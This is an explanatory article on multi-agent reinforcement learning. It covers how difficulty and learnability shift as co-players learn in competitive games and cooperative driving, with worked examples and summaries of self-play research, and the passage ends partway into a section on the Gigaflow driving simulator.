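# How the difficulty of a task changes as other agents learn: competitive games and cooperative traffic

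## What does it mean for a task to get harder when other agents learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. The agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward or a penalty. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents for board games, video games, robots and simulated cars. In many of these settings, the opponents, teammates or other drivers around the agent are often learning at the same time, so the difficulty of its task depends on how good they have become. For example, a stronger opponent makes a game of chess harder to win, but a more careful driver in the next lane usually makes a trip easier to finish safely.

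### Policies, co-players and the Markov game

The usual formal model for a single learner is the Markov decision process. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state) and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, such as one game or one trip, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Narvekar and colleagues use "task" to mean the environment that this model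 describes. Under that definition, changing the transition function changes the task, even if nothing looks different to the player.

With several agents, the model becomes a *Markov game*, or stochastic game, which Shapley proposed in 1953. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a list of players, a set of actions for each player, one transition function and a reward function for each player. At every step all the players act, the next state depends on all their actions, and each player receives its own reward. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) models a traffic scenario as a game of this kind in which each vehicle sees only what its sensors pick up. The road layout, the traffic rules and the physics of collisions determine the transitions, and each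 vehicle's reward can favour reaching its goal, keeping to its lane and avoiding crashes.

Write π for the policy of the agent in question and σ for the policies of all its *co-players*. "Co-player" is a neutral word for any other agent in the environment: an opponent where interests conflict, a partner where they coincide. The agent's expected return depends on both, so it takes two arguments:

J(π, σ) = the expected sum of the agent's own rewards when it follows π and its co-players follow σ.

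The states, actions, transition function and reward functions do not appear between the brackets because they stay put. They are the rules of the game. A change in σ leaves every one of them alone and still hands the agent a new task. To see how, take the agent's own point of view, from which only its own action is a choice and the co-players' actions are things that happen. Averaging over those actions gives the transition function that the agent in effect faces:

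Tσ(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the co-players' possible joint actions b. T belongs to the rules. Tσ has σ inside it and moves whenever σ moves, and the expected reward for an action shifts in the same way. Think of a driver who pulls out of a side road at the same speed and into the same gap every day. Whether a collision follows depends on whether approaching drivers brake, and their habits can change without any change to the highway code.

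The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these agent-centred transitions as non-stationary even where the underlying environment is stationary. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that if the co-players' policies do not change, they are effectively part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This is true even if the fixed policies are random, as with a goalkeeper who tosses a coin before every penalty to decide which way to dive. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent algorithms suffice against co-players of this kind.

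For any given σ, the *best response* is the policy π that maximises J(π, σ). Difficulty arises when the co-players learn, because σ then changes and the best response can change too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as a moving learning target. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, so learning can settle there. Equilibria exist under fairly general conditions, though *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a game may have more than one.

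*Self-play* is training in an environment whose other agents run the same policy as the learning agent or earlier versions of it. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it more broadly to include other evolving agents. In the driving work of Koprulu and colleagues, one policy controls all the vehicles, so σ is a set of copies of π and the return is J(π, π). The learning algorithm adjusts π to do better among the co-players it has just trained with. The co-players then receive the new weights too, so the agent faces a somewhat different task. An *autocurriculum* is the sequence of new challenges that arises in this way, without a designer.

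### Three quantities behind one word

If the agent's policy stays fixed and only its co-players change, a fall in J(π, σ), which we call the current return, means the task has become harder in the plainest sense, because the same behaviour now earns less. For a task that ends in success or failure, the current return is the success rate p. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), which is about the order in which to give a model its training problems, defines difficulty as 1 − p under the current policy. In that setting, each problem stays fixed while the policy changes. When other agents are also learning, both can change, so a fall in p alone does not show whether the agent got worse or its co-players got better at stopping it.

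Task difficulty can also be measured by the best attainable return, the maximum of J(π, σ) over all policies π with σ fixed as it currently stands. This maximum does not depend on the agent's current policy. An agent can do badly even when a different policy would beat its co-players every time, or because no policy could do better.

Tasks also differ in how much an agent has left to learn from them. For win-or-lose tasks, a common measure is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 0.5. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability in *No Regrets*. One of their reasons for the formula is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so the product approximates the expected improvement. It is also the variance of a win-or-lose outcome, so it measures how inconsistently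 the agent performs. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) reports learnability for training levels, and Koprulu and colleagues use it to pick traffic scenarios.

The two zeros follow from how these algorithms learn. After each action, the agent compares the outcome with its estimate of what would happen. The difference is the *advantage*, and the algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, an accurate estimate matches the outcome. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out that for many algorithms the advantage is then zero at every step, so the task contributes nothing to the update.

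So a very hard task can be useless for training. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on pools of tasks and varied only the rule for choosing the next one. In one environment the agent steered a point mass through a gate to a goal; in another it rearranged markers on a grid by a sequence of commands. The reward in both was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After a million training steps, agents trained with a rule that favoured high p(1 − p), with p taken from their own value estimates, had a mean reward of 0.71 in both environments. Uniform random choice gave 0.36 on the gate task and 0.64 on the grid task, so the advantage over it was modest on the grid. A rule that favoured the tasks with the highest failure rate gave only 0.01 on both, which is strong evidence against choosing the hardest tasks first.

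Rutherford and colleagues found the same distinction with simulated robots navigating obstacles. Choosing levels by failure rate, 1 − p, worked about as well as choosing them by p(1 − p), provided that impossible levels were removed first. Without that filter it did poorly, because an impossible level has a failure rate of 1 and so always ranks first.

The filter supplies information about the best attainable success rate, p*. Tzannetos and colleagues start from a formula that includes it, p(p* − p). The factor in brackets is the *regret*, the gap between the best attainable return and the current one. They derive the formula for a simple learner with two actions, one of which succeeds with probability p* while the other never succeeds. For this learner, one attempt is expected to move the policy's parameters towards their target by 2η · p · (1 − p/p*), where η is the learning rate. With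 p* = 1 this reduces to 2η · p(1 − p), the familiar measure times a constant. They set p* to 1 in their experiments because they rarely had a way to know it, and they acknowledge that this could mislead where even the best policy succeeds less than half the time.

Assuming p* = 1 is reasonable for a robot in a solvable maze, but often not for an agent among other agents. Since p* can never exceed 1, p(p* − p) can never exceed p(1 − p), so the simpler formula is best read as an upper bound on how much there is to learn. A low value means there is little to learn, but a high value is possible even when there is nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their claim to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, so it doesn't cover tasks with a co-player who randomises.

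When several agents share a scenario, p(1 − p) can be calculated for each agent or for the group as a whole. Rutherford and colleagues calculate it for each robot and add up the results, while Koprulu and colleagues take p as the fraction of all controlled vehicles that reach their goals. Suppose two of four vehicles always succeed and the other two always fail. The fraction is 0.5, which gives the maximum pooled score of 0.25, but each vehicle's own score is zero. A pooled score can therefore be high even when no individual vehicle gets a mixed result to learn from.

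### A penalty kick

A constructed example shows how far the three quantities can come apart. A kicker shoots left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The keeper dives left with probability q (both directions as the kicker sees them), saves every shot on the side of the dive and misses every other shot. The kicker scores by shooting left when the keeper dives right, or the reverse, so the scoring rate is

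0.7 · (1 − q) + 0.3 · q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

Suppose the keeper begins by always diving right (q = 0) and learns from experience with this one kicker. Diving left saves 70% of the shots and diving right saves 30%, so learning raises q until it reaches 1. As q rises, the kicker's scoring rate falls from 0.7 through 0.5 to 0.3. The task has become harder for the kicker, in the sense of current return, even though the kicker has changed nothing.

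The best attainable rate changes differently. A kicker who knows q shoots to the side that the keeper leaves open more often and scores with probability 1 − q or q, whichever is larger. This probability falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0.5 at q = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at q = 1. At q = 1, training has made the keeper very effective against the kicker it trained with, but a newcomer who always shoots right will score every time. Only a keeper with q = 0.5 holds every possible kicker to the same rate, which matters when opponents are unfamiliar.

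At q = 0, the kicker expects to score with probability 0.7. A shot to the left always goes in, for an advantage of +0.3, and a shot to the right never does, for an advantage of −0.7. Both outcomes push the policy toward shooting left more often. At q = 0.5, the kicker expects to score with probability 0.5, so each goal has an advantage of +0.5 and each save has an advantage of −0.5. Goals and saves are equally likely on both sides, so the pushes cancel on average and the policy drifts randomly. No policy could do better than the current one, yet p(1 − p) is at its peak of 0.25 because the keeper dives at random. The version with p* correctly gives 0.5 · (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

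### A crossing

In a second constructed example, the other agent's skill helps the driver. A driver makes an error at 10% of crossings, say by pulling out too early. The driver coming the other way can prevent a collision by braking, but fails to do so with probability e. A collision requires both failures, so its probability per crossing is 0.1 · e, which is 5% if the other driver is inattentive (e = 0.5) and 0.1% if they are very attentive (e = 0.01).

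The driver who errs still pulls out too early at one crossing in ten, but its success rate has risen from 95% to 99.9%. The best attainable rate is 100% in both cases, because in this simple model a driver who makes no errors has no collisions. Since p* = 1, the simple measure of learnability is correct, and it drops from 0.0475 to about 0.001. Out of every hundred errors, fifty used to end in a collision and now only one does, so the driver has as much to correct as before but far less evidence that anything needs correcting. If it were put back among inattentive drivers, its collision rate would return to 5%.

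| Constructed case | Current success rate p | Best attainable p* | p(1 − p) | p(p* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper always dives right (q = 0) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Keeper dives either way (q = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Keeper always dives left (q = 1) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Other driver inattentive (e = 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Other driver attentive (e = 0.01) | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

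The crossing model is crude in that it counts only collisions, and this matters for training. A reward that also penalized the driver for near misses, or for forcing others to brake hard, would preserve some of the lost evidence, since those events would still happen as often as the driver's errors.

### From pure conflict to shared interests

The two examples differ in how the agents' rewards relate to each other. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a *common-payoff game*, all agents receive the same reward. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual cooperative setting this way. In a *mixed-motive game*, the agents' interests partly conflict and partly align. The general definition of a Markov game covers all three, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two-player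 zero-sum game as a special case.

These games can be placed on a scale from competitive to cooperative by splitting the rewards into two parts. If two agents have rewards r₁ and r₂, the shared part is c = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and the contested part is d = (r₁ − r₂)/2, so r₁ = c + d and r₂ = c − d. In a zero-sum game c is always zero, in a common-payoff game d is always zero, and in a mixed-motive game both vary with what the agents do. The penalty kick is at the competitive end. If the kicker gets 1 for a goal and the keeper gets 1 for a save, c is always 1/2, and a constant that no action can change doesn't affect anyone's choices. The crossing is at the cooperative end if only collisions count and they are equally bad for both drivers.

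Real traffic lies between the two, because drivers also want to get somewhere and sometimes want the same piece of road at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two cars reach a narrow gap together. Whoever goes first loses nothing, whoever waits loses 5 points for the delay, and each loses 1,000 if they collide. If one car waits, the shared part is −2.5 and the contested part is 2.5 in favour of the car that went first. If they collide, the shared part is −1,000 and the contested part is zero. The drivers disagree over who should lose 5 points, but each is at least 995 points better off if they avoid a collision. That makes traffic a mixed-motive game with largely shared interests. The rewards that Koprulu and colleagues use for training fit this description, because they depend on reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, with no bonus for another vehicle's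 failure.

Whether driving counts as a cooperative or competitive task depends as much on the reward function as on the road. If the penalty for a collision drops from 1,000 to 10, the conflict over who goes first matters much more by comparison. Rewarding the cars for finishing ahead of each other turns the task into a race.

How a co-player's improvement affects an agent that stays the same depends on where the game lies on the scale. Suppose a co-player changes its policy and raises its own expected return against the agent's fixed π. By definition, J(π, σ) falls by the same amount in a zero-sum game and rises by the same amount in a common-payoff game. In a mixed-motive game, the direction depends on how the co-player improved. Both drivers benefit if the co-player learned to brake in time, but the agent is delayed if the co-player learned to push in first.

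The rule applies to co-players that have improved *against this agent*. A keeper who trained with a kicker who mostly shoots right would settle at q = 0 and concede 70% of the example kicker's shots, so a keeper with an impressive record against others is not necessarily a hard opponent for this kicker. Self-play meets the condition more closely, because the co-players are copies of the agent. If an update in a symmetric two-player game produces a policy π′ that does better than the old policy π when each plays with a copy of π, then π does worse with π′ than with its own copy in a zero-sum game, and better in a common-payoff game.

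## Why does a competitive game stay difficult as opponents improve?

An agent that trains against copies of itself cannot pull ahead of them, because every improvement to its policy reaches its opponents too. Take a game that is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and rewards, and that never ends in a draw. Write P(A, B) for the probability that policy A beats policy B. One of the two always wins, so

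P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1.

When B is a copy of A, the two terms are equal, so each must be 1/2. This is true whether A is a beginner or a champion, so p(1 − p), the measure of learnability, stays at its maximum of 0.25 throughout training. In the crossing example, by contrast, learnability fell almost to zero when the other driver became attentive.

Real games depart from this ideal in small ways. White has an advantage in chess, but the symmetry returns if the players swap colours and count both games. Draws matter more because they make the results vary less. If a share d of the games between two copies ends in a draw, and a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the variance of the result is 1 − d. When nine games in ten are drawn, the variance is a tenth of what it would be without draws. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw and can learn nothing more from each other.

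The same conclusion follows from the rating system used in chess. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use the Elo model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))).

Here f(v) is player v's rating and α sets the scale. The derivative of this with respect to f(v) is α · p(1 − p), where p is the chance that v wins. It measures how much a small gain in rating improves that chance. On the usual chess scale, a player 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning, so p ≈ 0.91 and p(1 − p) ≈ 0.083, a third of the maximum. At 800 points ahead, p(1 − p) is about 0.01. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training against a much weaker opponent yields no learning signal. An agent that practises against a fixed opponent will outgrow it, whereas self-play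 keeps the rating gap at zero.

An agent's success rate can hold steady at 50% whether it is improving rapidly or not at all. In the penalty kick example, p(1 − p) can stay at 0.25 even when no policy could do better than the current one. Researchers therefore have to measure strength in some other way, for instance by playing the agent against its older versions or outside opponents.

### Where the new challenges come from

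*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the term "autocurriculum". It describes a single player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

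Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how good a policy is relative to the alternatives. The kicker in the penalty example faces one when the keeper starts diving the other way. An agent usually has to try actions that look inferior to discover anything new. But when learning opponents create a series of such challenges, the agent can keep choosing what currently looks best and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the opponents change what works. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

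### Simulated wrestling and football

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tested how much agents with simulated bodies could learn from competition alone. They used a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. The agents played four one-on-one games: racing past each other to opposite goals, blocking an opponent's way, sumo wrestling, and taking and saving penalty kicks. The main reward was +1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing. In sumo, both players received −1,000 for a draw, which gave both a reason to avoid a stalemate and meant the game was not quite zero-sum.

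At first, the agents could not learn from this reward, because a humanoid that moves at random falls over and a kicker that cannot walk never scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, then phased it out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The 50% argument applies only when games produce winners, and games between complete beginners may not.

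After that, the agents developed skills that nobody had specifically rewarded. Blockers raised their arms, and their opponents learned to duck. Kickers feinted left and right before shooting. In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. To check whether the early reward explained these results, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received it throughout training. They lost clearly to the agents that finished training on wins and losses alone, and in sumo they learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring.

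Some of what the wrestlers learned was useful outside the game. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and compared it with an agent trained alone to walk. At the weakest wind force, the sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, and the walker for 179. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95, so the sumo agent had lost most of its advantage.

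In the same experiment, when Bansal and colleagues trained agents only against the latest version of their opponent, one agent took an early lead and the other could not recover. This can happen because the 50% argument applies to copies, while two separately trained agents can become unequal in skill. Once one of them wins nearly every game, p(1 − p) is close to zero for both.

Their remedy was to use older versions of the opponent as well. To find out how old, they trained four sumo agents of each body type, each with a different range of past opponents, and played them against one another. These are the average win rates against the other three:

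| Opponents chosen from | Humanoid sumo | Ant sumo |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The most recent fifth of training | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The most recent half of training | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| The whole of training | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Practising only against the latest version was worst for both bodies, but the best range differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. An agent playing against a humanoid that cannot stand wins easily and learns nothing. Each setting had only one agent, so chance may explain some of the differences, especially the small ones.

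### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest record of strategies and counter-strategies. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any were visible, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

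At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use a ramp to climb over the walls, and after only 10 million more, the hiders had started moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

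Hiders and seekers have different jobs, so their success rates need not be equal and the 50% argument does not apply. The game stayed difficult because each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, and the environment contained a solution. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting conditions less, fewer stages appeared. They also concluded that the environment allowed a limited range of strategies and that the agents were unlikely to get beyond the six stages.

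Baker and colleagues warn that in a contest between learners, a team's reward does not show whether both sides are improving or neither is. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because a team of one or two often had no time to lock all the boxes. So the researchers also tested the agents on five new tasks with the same objects, comparing them with agents trained to explore and agents that started from scratch. The agents with hide-and-seek training did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, including one that required remembering a starting position. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, even though they had already built shelters in hide-and-seek. Baker and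 colleagues suspect that the networks had learned the skill in a form that was hard to separate from the game.

### Going round in circles

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy built on earlier ones, but self-play in rock-paper-scissors makes no lasting progress. If the current policy mostly plays rock, training against copies of itself favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, yet after three changes the agent is back where it started, which DeepMind (2019) describes as "chasing its tail".

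Balduzzi and colleagues show that any symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised agents, such as neural networks, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, so an improvement against one opponent is an improvement against all of them. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Self-play relies on the transitive part, since it assumes that a policy that beats its predecessor will also beat everything its predecessor could beat.

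Their "disc game" is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the result for agent v against agent w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ = |v| · |w| · sin θ,

where θ is the anticlockwise angle from v to w and a positive result is a win for v. Each agent beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. The best response to any opponent away from the centre is a quarter-turn clockwise from it, on the rim, so a series of best responses returns to its starting point after four steps. The agent at the centre draws with everyone, and nobody can exploit it. Gradual self-play never gets there. The direction of improvement against a copy is at right angles to the line from the centre, and a small step in that direction ends slightly further out. At every point on the way round, the agent has a clear signal telling it how to beat its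 copy, and following the signal gets it nowhere.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people play have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play have their own strengths and weaknesses, and narrow at the tip, where skill decides nearly everything.

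Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a game can have very long cycles of strategies at intermediate skill levels, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, each player could spend the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes a number. Both players then look up the two numbers in an agreed table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle, and they calculate that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays like this, though, and the proof doesn't show that a learning agent would run into such long cycles.

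Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running search programs at different strengths, and recorded their results against each other. They then simulated a simple learner that kept a population of opponents, starting with the weakest. At each step, it replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. In the real games, a learner with a small population kept cycling through the same players. Above a critical population size, it reached the strongest player in almost all of these games. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

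This is good evidence that variety among opponents matters and that the amount needed depends on the game, but weaker evidence that cycles disappear among the strongest players. Search programs of increasing depth tend to play sensibly, while a neural network can play very well in most positions and terribly in a few. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may find policies that beat their training opponents but are still easy to exploit, and they cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

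An agent can also get worse by forgetting. If every copy stops using an old strategy, the network no longer practises against it and may lose the ability to beat it. Leibo and colleagues warn that a new generation can then lose to an older one, which lets abandoned strategies return. But forgetting is sometimes harmless. They note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered several standard human sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because they were inferior.

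### Practising against the past

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, addresses both problems by having each player respond to everything its opponent has done so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history starts with a single rock, the best response is paper. Against a history of one rock and one paper, the best response is still paper, which beats the rock and draws with the paper. Scissors becomes the best response only after paper has come to dominate the history, and it then takes a longer run of scissors to bring back rock. The player keeps cycling through the three choices, but more and more slowly, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the whole history approach a third each, which is the equilibrium. The player's latest choice never settles down, so a researcher should keep the average over the whole history.

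*Fictitious self-play* trains an agent's current policy against a uniform mixture of all its earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) introduced a version with two neural networks. One learns to beat the other agents, and the second learns the agent's average behaviour by imitating its past play. In Leduc poker, a small poker game used in research, the method approached an equilibrium where common reinforcement learning methods diverged. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses the method to train humanoid boxers, which choose among motions learned beforehand rather than controlling every joint from scratch.

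A uniform mixture becomes wasteful over time. After 100 versions, only one game in a hundred is against the latest, and many of the rest are against opponents that the agent beats with ease. *Prioritized fictitious self-play* gives more games to the opponents that cause trouble. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, give the rule as follows. Agent A meets the stored opponent B with probability

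f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the stored opponents C. One choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^k, which favours opponents that A seldom beats, and more strongly so for larger k. For a made-up pool of three opponents, the shares of training games come out like this:

| Stored opponent | A's chance of winning | Uniform | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% |
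| Recent version | 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 28% |
| Awkward version | 0.2 | 33% | 57% | 71% |

With k = 1, the early version has a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the recent one 0.5 and the awkward one 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.4, gives the shares in the table. The awkward version is most likely to reveal a strategy that A has forgotten how to beat.

Favouring opponents that an agent seldom beats is safer than favouring tasks that it often fails, because a symmetric game has no impossible opponents. The agent could always win half the time by copying its opponent's policy. A low win rate therefore shows that the agent has something to learn, at least if its network can represent a better policy.

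The best-known use of this rule is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play had not been enough to produce strong agents for this game. AlphaStar's agents first learned by imitating human games, then trained for 44 days in a league of almost 900 past and current players. The main agents played against each other and the league's past versions. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Some exploiters played only against the current main agents, which then had to fix the weaknesses these exploiters found.

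In a smaller comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play produced a highly rated agent that was more forgetful, as measured by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions. The full league showed little sign of cycling. The exploiters became less successful over time, and recent players largely dominated older ones. In anonymous online games, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues point out, though, that these games did not test whether someone could find a weakness by playing the same agent repeatedly.

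Difficulty depends on the setting as well as the opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues note that an empty arena might be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, and a maze of corridors hardest against a defensive one. In their worked example, choosing the arena and the opponent separately, each for having the highest average regret, gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, while choosing them together gives a pair with a regret of 0.6. In two competitive games, their method, which stores a separate set of difficult arenas for each past opponent, trained more robust agents than the alternatives they tried.

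### What copies never try

An agent that trains against copies of itself is tested only on what those copies do. Bansal and colleagues noticed that, after long training, their wrestlers did well against the opponents they had trained with and poorly against those from other training runs. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary of the same work, describes policies "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents". Training three policies together, with each facing the others and their past versions, produced a humanoid that did significantly better against one trained by ordinary self-play. This made little difference for the ant, perhaps because separately trained ants behaved much alike.

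A program can have the same problem at a far higher level of skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second program solely to beat this fixed opponent. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

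The attacking program beat KataGo even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle includes a program that was supposed to be near the highest level of skill, where few such cycles should remain.

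*Exploitability* is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can do better than the value of the game. If the players alternate colours, an equilibrium player of Go would win at least half its games against anyone. An attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 in win probability. Throughout training, KataGo would have won half its games against equal copies of itself, and that win rate did not reveal the weakness. Presumably its copies seldom attacked rings of stones in this way, so it had little practice defending them.

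Training a Go program against a known attack can still leave it open to new ones. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-made positions that contain the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training the program against them, and replacing the type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. This is evidence against the idea that an agent can fix a weakness after seeing only a few examples of it. Go is also a favourable case for defence, because the rules are fixed, the players have perfect information, and the program is already far better than humans.

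Similar weaknesses also appear outside Go. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for situations in a football video game in which TiZero, a leading pre-trained policy, makes errors. The search varied features such as the ball's position and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference policy. These situations were varied, and some involved the offside rule.

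### Language models that play against themselves

Competitive self-play is now also used to train language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) had a model play short text-based games against continuously updated copies of itself. The games were noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. This approach is appealing because the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to write problems or check answers.

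Some of these games give one player an advantage from the start. In Kuhn poker, the player who acts first loses slightly on average even with perfect play. If the learning algorithm compared both players' results with the same expected value, it would treat part of this handicap as a sign of bad decisions. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the expected value separately for each role in each game. Without these separate estimates, training became unstable and the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

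The main result was that training on Kuhn poker alone improved a four-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B, by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. The same model improved less when it was trained to imitate 25,000 expert game records. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from poker to habits that the game rewards and that are useful elsewhere, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. A seven-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in reasoning gained only 2.0% on average, which suggests that some of the smaller model's gain came from habits that other training can also provide.

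Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker are too small to keep getting harder as players improve. Good players of noughts and crosses always draw against each other. Kuhn poker still produces winners and losers after both players reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, because the deal is random.

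## Why does driving get easier as the other drivers improve?

Cars driven by copies of the same program can all reach their destinations, whereas copies of a chess program win only half their games against each other, however good they become. An update that helps one car brake in time helps every other car do so too. Each car then makes fewer mistakes and copes better with the mistakes the others still make. The whole group's success rate, p, can approach 100%, and as it does, learnability, measured by p(1 − p), approaches zero.

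The main example is Gigaflow, a driving simulator that researchers at Apple built for self-play. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

### One policy for every road user

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world contains 1 to 150 road users, who start at random positions on one of eight road maps and have to reach random destinations. The simulator also stretches, shears and flips the maps, which gives 128 variants. The training uses no scripted dangerous situations and no recordings of human drivers.

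The same policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It has about three million parameters, and a second network of the same size estimates the expected return. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of changes to a vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration. It receives the road layout, the vehicle's own speed and size, and the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 other road users within 200 metres, but not their destinations.

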